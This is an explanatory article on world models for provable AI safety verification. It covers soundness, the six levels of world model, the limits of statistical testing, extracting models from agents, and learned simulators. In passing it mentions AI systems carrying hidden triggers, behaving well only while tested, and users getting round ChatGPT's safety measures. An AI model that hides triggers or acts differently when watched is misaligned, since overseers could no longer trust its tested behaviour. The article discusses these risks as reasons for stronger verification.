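# World models for safety verification, from no model at all to models proved from physical law

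## What a safety verifier needs from a model of the world

In AI safety research, a world model is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to an AI system's actions. Engineers can use it to try to prove that those actions will have acceptable effects, much as a structural engineer calculates the load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named this family of methods "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and sorted the ways of obtaining a world model into six levels. Some levels rely on neural networks that learn to predict, some on equations that people write or check, and one on a formal proof from fundamental physics.

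Outside safety research, the term "world model" is used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and adds that some people see a world model inside any competent agent. Most of these exist to help an AI system act well. Safety verification instead needs a model that lets people prove things about the effects the system will have.

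### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

A driverless cart that carries boxes around a warehouse might have a rule never to send its motor a speed command above 2 metres per second. An engineer can check this rule by examining the control program alone, because whether any input can produce such a command doesn't depend on who works in the warehouse or whether the floor is wet. The cart might also have a rule never to hit a person. The program alone isn't enough to check that rule, because the same command, "forward at 1 metre per second", is harmless in an empty aisle but can break an ankle in a crowded one. The engineer also needs a description of where people can be, how they move and how far the cart rolls after it brakes.

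Dalrymple (2024) makes the same distinction in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A specification that mentions only an AI system's inputs and outputs can express adversarial robustness (roughly, that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer), "but not any physical kind of safety".

Guaranteed safe AI therefore has three parts. The world model describes the environment. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. For example, it might require that the chance of the cart touching anyone during a shift stay below one in a million. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, given the world model. It examines the system's policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and produces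 a certificate that other people can check.

Each certificate Dalrymple has in mind states that if condition A holds for some part of the system at one time, then the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a given range. For the cart, A might be "at least 3 metres from the nearest person and slower than 2 metres per second", and B might be "has stopped without contact". Finding a proof of such a statement can be very hard, and Dalrymple would leave the search to powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. A small, simple program would then check the proof they produce. This protects against a faulty proof but not a faulty world model, because the checker takes the model as given.

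Some specifications depend more on the world model than the cart's specification does. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. Checking this requires a model that can predict what would have happened without the controller's action, because logs record only what did happen.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, advised thinking of the verifier's world model as separate from the AI system, whose own internal picture of the world is easily confused with it. She was speaking in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, after the host asked whether current AI systems have world models. Keeping the two separate helps the verifier catch the system's mistakes. If the cart controller's internal model wrongly rules out people walking behind the shelving,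 and the verifier relies on the same model, the verifier will approve the dangerous action that results from the error.

Ammann also does not think testing alone is enough, because nobody can test every case. A system might contain a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, or might behave well because it is being tested, and a powerful system will change the world enough to encounter situations no tester thought of. A model helps because one line of mathematics can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a formula for stopping distance can cover every speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, while a test drive covers only the speeds driven. The formula still has to be right, and the most common objection to the whole approach is that a proof about a model may not carry over to the world.

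### The formal definition

In an appendix to their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions, each of them over pairs of an observation and a next state. Write *S* for the possible states, *O* for the possible observations, and Δ(*O* × *S*) for all the probability distributions over such pairs. Then for a state *s* and an action *a*:

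*W*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ Δ(*O* × *S*)

The state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the cart's speed and the position of each worker. The observation is what reaches the system's sensors, such as a camera image in which a shelf hides one of the workers. Because the definition separates the two, a proof can account for harm that the system cannot see in advance.

This definition is unusual in using a set of distributions, where the standard framework for decisions under incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, uses one. In Zhu's notation, the next state follows *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*), where *e* is the agent's environment. Each combination of environment, state and action has exactly one such distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next state.

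A verifier often has no grounds for such a complete list of probabilities. Suppose the manufacturer has tested the cart's brakes many thousands of times and found that they fail once in a thousand attempts. The model can use that figure as a probability. This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which the modeller does not know what will happen but can put a number on it. The modeller has no such data on whether a worker will step out from behind a shelf. A guess of 1 per cent would give a collision probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per crossing, but the true figure may be many times higher once the company moves the coffee machine to the far side of the aisle. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, meaning that no single probability can be trusted.

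The set solves the problem by leaving the number out. It contains one distribution in which the worker steps out and another in which the worker stays put, and says nothing about which is likelier. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, listing several possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so that a proof must cover all of them. The verifier looks for the worst member of the set:

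worst-case risk = max { *P*(collision) : *P* ∈ *W*(*s*, *a*) }

Here the maximum risk is one in 1,000, from the distribution in which the worker steps out, and this bound holds wherever the coffee machine is placed. Adding every mixture of the two distributions to the set would not change the maximum, because the risk under a mixture lies between the risks under the two distributions.

This kind of caution greatly raises the calculated risk over a long run. If the cart makes 1,000 crossings and brake failures are independent, the worst case has a worker stepping out every time, and the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With the 1 per cent guess, it would have been about 1 per cent. An engineer who finds 63 per cent intolerable has to either change the system, by fitting a second brake or a barrier that keeps people out of the aisle, or learn something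 that justifies removing the worst distributions from the set.

In a list of open research questions at the end of his plan, Dalrymple argues that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural way to define "equally likely", so a model cannot always treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. For example, there is no obvious uniform distribution over the ways a warehouse worker might behave. He concludes that nondeterminism is a distinct form of caution, which adding more probabilities to a model cannot replace.

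*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, applies the same distinction to whole histories. Probability expresses uncertainty about which course events will take, and nondeterminism expresses uncertainty about which distribution over those courses is correct. The paper also uses this distinction to answer the common complaint that a proof about the physical world would need complete data on the initial state. A deterministic model would need such data, but a model that returns sets can allow for a worker behind every shelf without data on where any worker is.

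Ammann kept both kinds of uncertainty when, as the programme's new director, she rewrote the British agency's plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). She changed much of the rest, including moving £18 million from training AI models to software tools. She describes formal modelling as widening in scope from deterministic models to probabilistic ones and then to "imprecise probabilistic" ones, the mathematicians' term for models with sets of distributions.

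### Soundness, precision and predictive accuracy

A model can be called "accurate" in more than one sense, and the differences matter to a verifier. Suppose an AI system runs the fans in a cabinet of electronics whose parts fail above 60 degrees. A world model might specify only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees when the fans are on. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a claim of this sort to show that a model can be right without giving an exact value.

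If the temperature never reaches 50 with the fans on, the claim is sound. A model is sound if its predicted set of possible outcomes always includes what really happens, however wide that set is. A model is more precise when that set is narrower. "Below 50" is not precise, because it allows for both 21 degrees and 49, but it is enough for this cabinet, since anything below 50 is also below 60. A sound model that predicted a range of 20 to 35 degrees would be more precise, but a verifier could not use it to prove anything more about the safety of the parts. "Below 500" would also be sound, but a verifier that relied on it could not approve any way of running the fans.

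Logicians make a related distinction between soundness, where everything that follows from the model is true, and completeness, where everything true follows from the model. A verifier needs soundness and can usually do without completeness. A model that allows for everything that can happen in the world, and perhaps for some things that cannot, is usually called a sound overapproximation.

A model can have high predictive accuracy without being sound. Predictive accuracy measures how close a model's predictions come to what happens, on average or in a stated set of cases. A neural network trained on a year of the cabinet's records might predict its temperature with an average error of 0.3 degrees. Suppose the AI system proposes to save power by switching the fans off for ten minutes. The network predicts 46 degrees, as it would on most days, and the verifier approves. But the day is hot,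 a filter is clogged, and the cabinet reaches 65 degrees. A cruder model that only bounded the temperature below 70 degrees with the fans off would have been sound, and would have led the verifier to refuse. The network is still much more accurate by the usual measure, because one large error in a year barely changes the average.

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows that a world model can be useful without a guarantee. The developers trained the robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. They settled on a simplified model with three extra springs. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, this model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified how large its errors could be. The article suggests adding a runtime monitor, which checks that observations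 still agree with the world model while the system runs, and a more cautious controller that takes over when they do not.

Good evidence about a model's predictions is not enough to establish safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about the plans built on it, the resulting behaviour and long-term operation, and warns that none of these automatically implies another. A small error about the filter that changes the planner's choice can matter more than a large but harmless error about the colour of the cabinet.

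The online discussion that followed the release of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was largely about how precise a verifier's world model needs to be. A sceptic argued that, for an AI system that writes software, even a cautious and sound model would have to block all code if it were too coarse to tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole. A model precise enough to tell them apart, the sceptic added, would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system itself. A defender of the paper replied that the model has to predict only the variables that the specification depends on, and only for the outputs the system might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. The sceptic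 was not persuaded, and answered that anything may influence the variables that matter and that existing tools already deal with bridges.

Whether the sceptic or the defender is right depends on the specification. A few quantities determine the cabinet's temperature, and an engineer can put a limit on each. No such short list exists for the specification "This program will not help anyone break into a bank", so the sceptic's argument is hard to answer in that case. The defender offered an intermediate case, a detailed computational model of the human body that could show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow, but conceded that no such model existed.

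Models also differ in readability, which is how far a person who knows the field can inspect a model, see what it assumes and find what is wrong with it. If the model of the cabinet is an equation with terms for fan speed, outside air and the heat of the parts, a technician may notice that it has no term for the filter, but nobody will notice that omission among a million network weights. Dalrymple considers human auditing of the model necessary because the model is the "root of trust" for everything the verifier proves.

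Strength of guarantee concerns what the verifier can establish once it has a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives examples of three sorts:

- A yes-or-no proof shows that a statement is true, such as that two subsystems never operate at the same time.
- A sound bound shows that a probability is no higher than some figure, such as a 1 per cent chance that a component exceeds 15 degrees.
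- A proof of convergence shows only that an estimate would approach a correct answer if the computation ran for long enough. The estimate at any given moment may be wrong, for instance because the computation has not yet come across some rare way of failing.

The period a guarantee covers also matters, as the cart's thousand crossings showed, and so does the model behind it. A yes-or-no proof based on the network that predicted 46 degrees would have been a strong guarantee about a cabinet that behaves differently from the real one.

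### The six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues number their levels of world model from 0 to 5. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the design of the system | A chatbot that learned from people's ratings of its answers |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose inner workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next few seconds of warehouse video |
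| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists already accept | A program that proposes models of an epidemic and rates the textbook model as plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, perhaps after a machine helped to write them | A model of a power grid in which engineers have checked every equation |
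| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws | A braking model with a proof that its range of stopping distances covers all that the underlying physics allows |
| 5 | No explicit model; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a program never sends a certain command, whatever its sensors report |

A causal model, which appears at levels 2 and 3, is a set of variables and equations that describe what would change if someone intervened to set one of the variables. A sound abstraction, which appears at level 4, is a simpler model that has been proved to include every behavior of a more detailed model. Under these definitions, a model that engineers derive by hand from the laws of physics and review carefully, but do not formally prove, belongs at level 3.

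The levels are ordered by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, regardless of how accurately it predicts or whether anyone can build it. A level 1 simulator trained on enough video might predict the cart's motion over the next second better than any equations engineers could write, but it would still rank below them because no one could read its assumptions. A level 4 model of the whole warehouse would rank above both, even if it took a century to finish. Whether higher levels actually give stronger guarantees at lower accuracy or greater expense is an empirical question that the ordering doesn't settle. Dalrymple's own programme set out to work at levels 2 to 4.

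Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, both do without a world model. At level 0, the system depends on assumptions about the world that nobody has written down, so a verifier has no basis for proving that the cart will not hit anyone. A level 5 proof needs no assumptions about the world, which makes it very strong but greatly limits what it can cover.

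## Two ways of having no world model

At level 0, developers run an AI system many times, count its failures, and infer from the results how it will behave later. This is the simplest way to learn how often a machine fails. Testing can count physical harm, but it reveals little about rare failures or new conditions. A level 5 proof covers all conditions but can rule out hardly any physical harm.

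### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the warehouse cart crosses an aisle *N* times without touching anyone. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a crossing ends in a collision, and assume that *p* is the same every time and that no crossing affects another. The chance of *N* crossings without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

A large *p* would make such a run very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out every value of *p* that would have given the observed run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left standing solves (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this gives

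*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

So after *N* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. If the cart makes 1,000 crossings without a collision, its collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with the same confidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser standard when they describe the simplest kind of safety testing. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean million, so the record supports their figure with only 63 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three million clean miles, and 99 per cent about 4.6 million. "Probably" is fair in the everyday sense, because someone who started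 out treating every failure rate as equally likely would also end up 63 per cent sure, with a 37 per cent chance remaining that the true rate is higher.

Real records usually contain failures. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles with no human driver. Under the same method, the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer collisions would have had a 5 per cent chance. That rate is about 6.3 per million miles, compared with 3 if there had been no collisions.

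Measuring rare failures takes far more driving. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

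Even that figure holds only if the fleet kills no one. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A tester would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Common failures need far less driving, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

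Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had found an even harsher limit for the software that flies aircraft (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*N* bound, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand.

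Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two such components each fail at most once in *n* uses, both will fail together at most once in *n*² uses. For example, a cart could have a camera and a laser scanner that each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times. About 3,000 trials of each without a miss would support those rates. If the misses are independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian once in a million times, a rate that would take three million trials to show directly.

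The reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A cloud of dust might blind the camera and the scanner at once, and the joint failure rate could then be close to one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for separately written programs that vote on each decision, and concluded that experiments cannot justify it at very low failure rates. Testing whether the cart's two sensors fail together only once in a million times would take the three million trials that redundancy was meant to avoid.

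### The driverless record so far

Fleets have since outgrown the hundred cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 275 million miles take about 16 months. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

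| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

An independent study also found a large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Counting has worked well for injuries on the streets where these cars already drive, and it is hard to imagine a hand-written model of city traffic that would be more convincing.

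Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, as the company itself says. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Meanwhile, Waymo's researchers have reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with Waymo's software driving one of the cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulator reproduces cars, roads and the other driver's reactions, so Waymo was relying on a world model to make up for having too few miles.

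### The world model inside a test

The 3/*N* bound applies to future crossings only if *p* stays the same, and on real roads *p* varies from place to place. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the company advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Even within one city, the measured crash rate can depend on the counting method. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the independent study's main result, while Waymo's own figures show its cars having 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

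None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Suppose a car has driven three million clean miles on dry roads, so that its failure rate there is below one per million, and then moves to a city where one mile in a thousand is snowy. The record does not exclude a car that crashes on every snowy mile, so the most that testing alone can guarantee in the new city is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

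or about one failure per thousand miles. Nobody expects the car to be that bad. But the reasons for expecting better come from knowledge of tyres, ice and the car's sensors, which are exactly what an explicit world model would contain.

The system under test changes as well. Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because separating the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. Strictly, though, *N* resets to zero with every new version. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

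Other people may also change their behavior in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. Attackers are a worse problem because they choose which cases the system faces. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. If only one prompt in a billion makes a chatbot do something dangerous, a tester who picks prompts at random will almost certainly miss it, but a user who finds it can use it repeatedly.

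In the online discussion of the 2024 paper, one participant wondered whether a "world model" might simply be the set of assumptions behind a guarantee, for example that future cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Someone replied that this assumption could perhaps count as a world model, though the term in the paper referred to something much more detailed.

Testing relies on a world model, as the formal definition shows. In a world with one state and two possible observations, "collision" and "no collision", the set of possible collision probabilities *p* runs from 0 to 1 before any tests. After *N* trials without a collision, it runs from 0 to about 3/*N*, with 95 per cent confidence. The set shrinks only because the model assumes that *p* is the same on every trial. If *p* could take any value on each trial, a million trials without a collision would leave the next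 one as uncertain as the first. The model is very easy to understand, but its single assumption often fails.

Civil engineers once had little better to rely on. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, though better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too.

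### Does a capable agent contain a world model anyway?

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, without anyone giving them a model of their surroundings. They might still learn one, and a verifier might be able to extract it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Here, an agent is a system that receives a goal and selects actions to achieve it.

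Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from state *s* to state *s′* with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent's policy involves no randomness. The agent must also be competent, meaning that on every goal of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the shelf, then the lift, then the loading bay", its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

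In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the cart skids with unknown probability *P* whenever it turns on a wet patch of floor. The experimenter tells the agent to either switch on the blue lamp and then make the turn 100 times with at most 30 skids, or switch on the red lamp and then make the turn 100 times with more than 30 skids. A competent agent will switch on the lamp for the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats the choice with limits of 29, 31 and so on to find the limit at which the agent changes lamps. If it changes at about 20, then *P* is about 0.2. The experimenter only needs to see the first action each time, and the cart never has to drive onto the wet floor.

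For an estimate *P̂* obtained in this way, Richens and colleagues proved that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals. The longer goals are provably necessary. An agent that is perfect at goals about only the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because its choice of the best immediate action need not depend on their exact values.

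They tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment is tiny, but the result suggests that the method can still work when an agent doesn't fully meet the theorem's condition.

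The bound is weakest for rare failures, which matter most for safety. For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075 if the cart skids half the time, which is small enough to be useful. If the cart's brakes fail once in 1,000 times, the error may be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. To bring the guaranteed error down to the size of *P* itself, *n* has to be about 2/(*P*(1 − δ)), which is about 2,200 steps for a one-in-1,000 failure and 2.2 million for a one-in-a-million failure. The 3/*N* bound has the same problem, since the work it requires also grows in proportion to 1/*P*. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare transitions at all.

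Two papers from 2026 changed the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise their actions. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also showed that fewer, simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough for an error that shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

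In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether any real agent could be competent at every goal. They considered agents that choose actions by looking only at the current state and the goal. They proved that if such an agent is even slightly short of perfect, then for any δ below 1 the guarantee fails for some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that manages each step 99 per cent as well as possible will manage 500 such steps in a row less than 1 per cent as well as possible, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.007.

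This somewhat weakens the original paper's claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The agent's failure rate may not stay fixed as the goals get longer. However, the original proof requires competence only on a small family of goals, so it can still hold if the agent fails at others.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. For δ below one half, their bound is

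|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same δ of 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, this lowers the error bound from 0.075 to 0.037 for the cart that skids half the time. For brakes that fail one time in 1,000, the bound is 0.006, slightly worse than before.

### What a verifier could do with an extracted model

An estimate with an error bound almost meets the formal definition of a world model. If the extracted skid probability is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.05, then the set *W*(*s*, *a*) can contain every distribution with a skid probability between 0.15 and 0.25, and the verifier can look for the worst of them. Richens and colleagues see this as an answer to the worry that AI systems will learn to act in environments people cannot yet model. People could extract a better model from a more capable agent.

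Knowing δ is difficult because it measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy, whose success rate depends on the transition probabilities that the verifier is trying to find. Engineers could estimate δ by testing the agent, but they would again have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Bounding the error of a learned model poses a similar problem.

The certification algorithm of Lu and colleagues shows the circularity, because it takes the true probability of the transition as an input and issues a certificate only if that value lies inside the range implied by the agent's choices. A verifier can therefore use it to check whether an agent has learned a probability that people already know, but not to discover one that nobody knows.

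Such a check could still be useful. Engineers who have measured how the cart skids could compare their measurements with its answers to the lamp questions. If they measured 20 per cent and the cart's choices imply 2 per cent, they have probably found a dangerous gap in its training before it injured anyone, or else an error in their own measurements. The questions require only a system's choices, so they work even if its weights are secret.

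A verifier should be slower to rely on an extracted model as its only description of the world, because the model would omit whatever the agent fails to account for, such as the people behind the shelving. Somebody also has to list the states before asking the questions, and the model will leave out any state that isn't on the list. Richens and colleagues prove that the information in the model is present in the policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, so reading the model is not a reliable way to find out why the agent acts as it does.

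### Proofs that hold in every possible world

At Level 5, the verifier sets *W*(*s*, *a*) to all of Δ(*O* × *S*) instead of searching for the right model, so anything may follow any action. This description is always sound because it excludes nothing, but it is also as imprecise as possible. The verifier accepts a policy only if the policy meets the specification in every world the description allows.

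Some properties of programs pass this test. Suppose the last line of the cart's program compares the speed command with 2 metres per second and replaces anything higher with 2. A command of 2 or lower passes through unchanged, and a higher one becomes 2. Those two cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 2, even if the camera is broken, the warehouse is on fire or an attacker is feeding the cart false images.

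Proofs about longer programs have many more cases, but they still cover every possible input. A function meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, whereas a proof that the function always returns the larger number takes a few lines.

Cryptography has a famous example in the one-time pad. The sender writes a message as a string of *n* bits, *m*, and shares with the receiver a secret key, *k*, of *n* random bits. To encrypt the message, the sender flips each bit of *m* wherever *k* has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever *k* has a 0. Cryptographers write this as *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*. An eavesdropper sees only *c*. For any message *m* that the sender might have chosen, exactly one key would have produced *c*, and that key had probability 2⁻ⁿ, just like every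 other key. Hence

*P*(*c* | *m*) = 2⁻ⁿ for every *m*, and so *P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*)

The eavesdropper knows no more about the message after seeing *c* than before, apart from its length. The same method works with letters, where one key turns a six-letter ciphertext into ATTACK and another, equally likely key turns it into DEFEND. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. It holds no matter how intelligent the eavesdropper is or how much computing power they have, because the ciphertext alone contains no information about which message is real.

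The proof still has premises, and people can break them. The key must be random, secret and used only once. If a sender uses the same key for two messages, the eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts and the key cancels out:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union issued some pages of its one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers used the repeats to read part of its secret messages. The mathematical proof that a one-time pad is secure is correct, but it holds only if no page is used twice, and that depended on Soviet printers and clerks.

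A rule about physical outcomes hardly ever holds in every possible world. Suppose the specification forbids a state *B* in which the cart has injured a person. Every policy selects some first action *a*, and in some possible world *a* leads directly to *B* with probability 1. For example, the cart might move forward and crush someone's foot. Even a policy that never moves the cart will injure someone in a world where a passer-by trips over it. No policy can therefore meet the specification in all possible worlds.

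The specification could instead require the cart to cause no more harm than it would by doing nothing. Only a cart that does nothing satisfies this requirement in every possible world. If the policy ever moves the cart, there is some possible world in which that movement is fatal and staying still is harmless.

An engineer can make the rule true by adding conditions, such as "if the brakes deliver at least this much force, and nobody comes within 3 metres, the cart will not touch anyone". Such a statement can be true in every possible world, because worlds with bad brakes do not make it false. But the conditions now serve as a world model, and someone still has to check whether the brakes in this warehouse meet them.

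For this reason, level 5 is more useful for parts of a system than for the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, and suggest that engineers might treat its sensors at level 5 but could not be as rigorous about social phenomena. For the cart, this would mean proving that the speed command stays at or below 2 metres per second whatever the camera reports, then using an ordinary model of the brakes to calculate the stopping distance from that speed. The stopping distance would then not depend on the camera working. The proof cannot show that the cart will notice a person, because in some possible worlds the camera never shows one.

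Even the speed rule is about a number inside a program. Before that number affects the motor, a compiler has to translate the program, a processor has to run it, and a wire has to carry the result. Ordinary arithmetic can go wrong. A program that averages 2 billion and 2 billion by halving their sum should get 2 billion, but if the computer stores whole numbers in 32 bits, the sum can wrap around to −294,967,296, which gives a negative average. A verifier can deal with this by including the processor's arithmetic in the proof. But a stray particle can still flip a bit in the processor's memory, so the physical processor may not behave as its manual specifies.

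In practice, a level 5 guarantee for a working machine covers every possible world outside the machine but relies on a world model of the machine itself. Engineers usually accept this because chips follow their specifications far more reliably than warehouse workers follow theirs. Much of the evidence comes from counting failures across millions of nearly identical chips, so it is unusually safe to assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones.

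## Learned simulators and where their predictions fail

A level 1 world model is a learned simulator, a neural network that engineers train on recordings of an environment to predict what will happen next. The network learns patterns such as how people walk or how tyres grip a wet floor from the data, so engineers don't have to work them out. Learned simulators now forecast the weather better than physical equations do on most measures, and they generate street scenes in which driverless cars can practise. But a simulator that predicts familiar situations very well can still be very wrong about unfamiliar ones, and nobody can tell where its predictions become unreliable by reading the network's weights.

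### How a learned simulator works

Suppose engineers want a simulator for the warehouse cart. They begin with recordings of the cart at work, each a sequence of observations and actions, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂ and so on. An observation might be a camera image, and an action might be a motor command. A training program then repeats four steps millions of times:

1. It picks a moment *t* in a recording and gives the network the observations and actions up to that moment.
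2. The network compresses this history into a list of numbers, its internal state *z*ₜ, and outputs probabilities for the next observation, *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
3. The program looks up what the camera recorded next and calculates the loss, −log *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which is large if the network gave that observation a low probability.
4. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

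The loss determines what the network keeps in its internal state. If a worker walked behind a shelf five seconds ago, the next camera image will look almost the same as if the aisle had always been empty, so training does little to make the network keep track of the worker. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that two histories can be equivalent for the task the network learned and still differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe.

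To simulate a whole minute, engineers chain predictions. They draw one observation at random from the network's probabilities and add it to the history as though the camera had recorded it. The cart's policy chooses the next action, the network predicts again, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this chain a rollout.

From the second step onwards, the network is working from its own output, errors included. Suppose each prediction adds an error of ε to the cart's position and multiplies the error already there by λ. After *H* steps, the total is

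ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᴴ⁻¹) = ε(λᴴ − 1) / (λ − 1)

for any λ other than 1. With ε at 1 centimetre and 50 steps, the final error is about 10 centimetres if λ is 0.9, 50 centimetres if λ is 1, and more than 11 metres if λ is 1.1. A test of single predictions would give all three simulators the same score.

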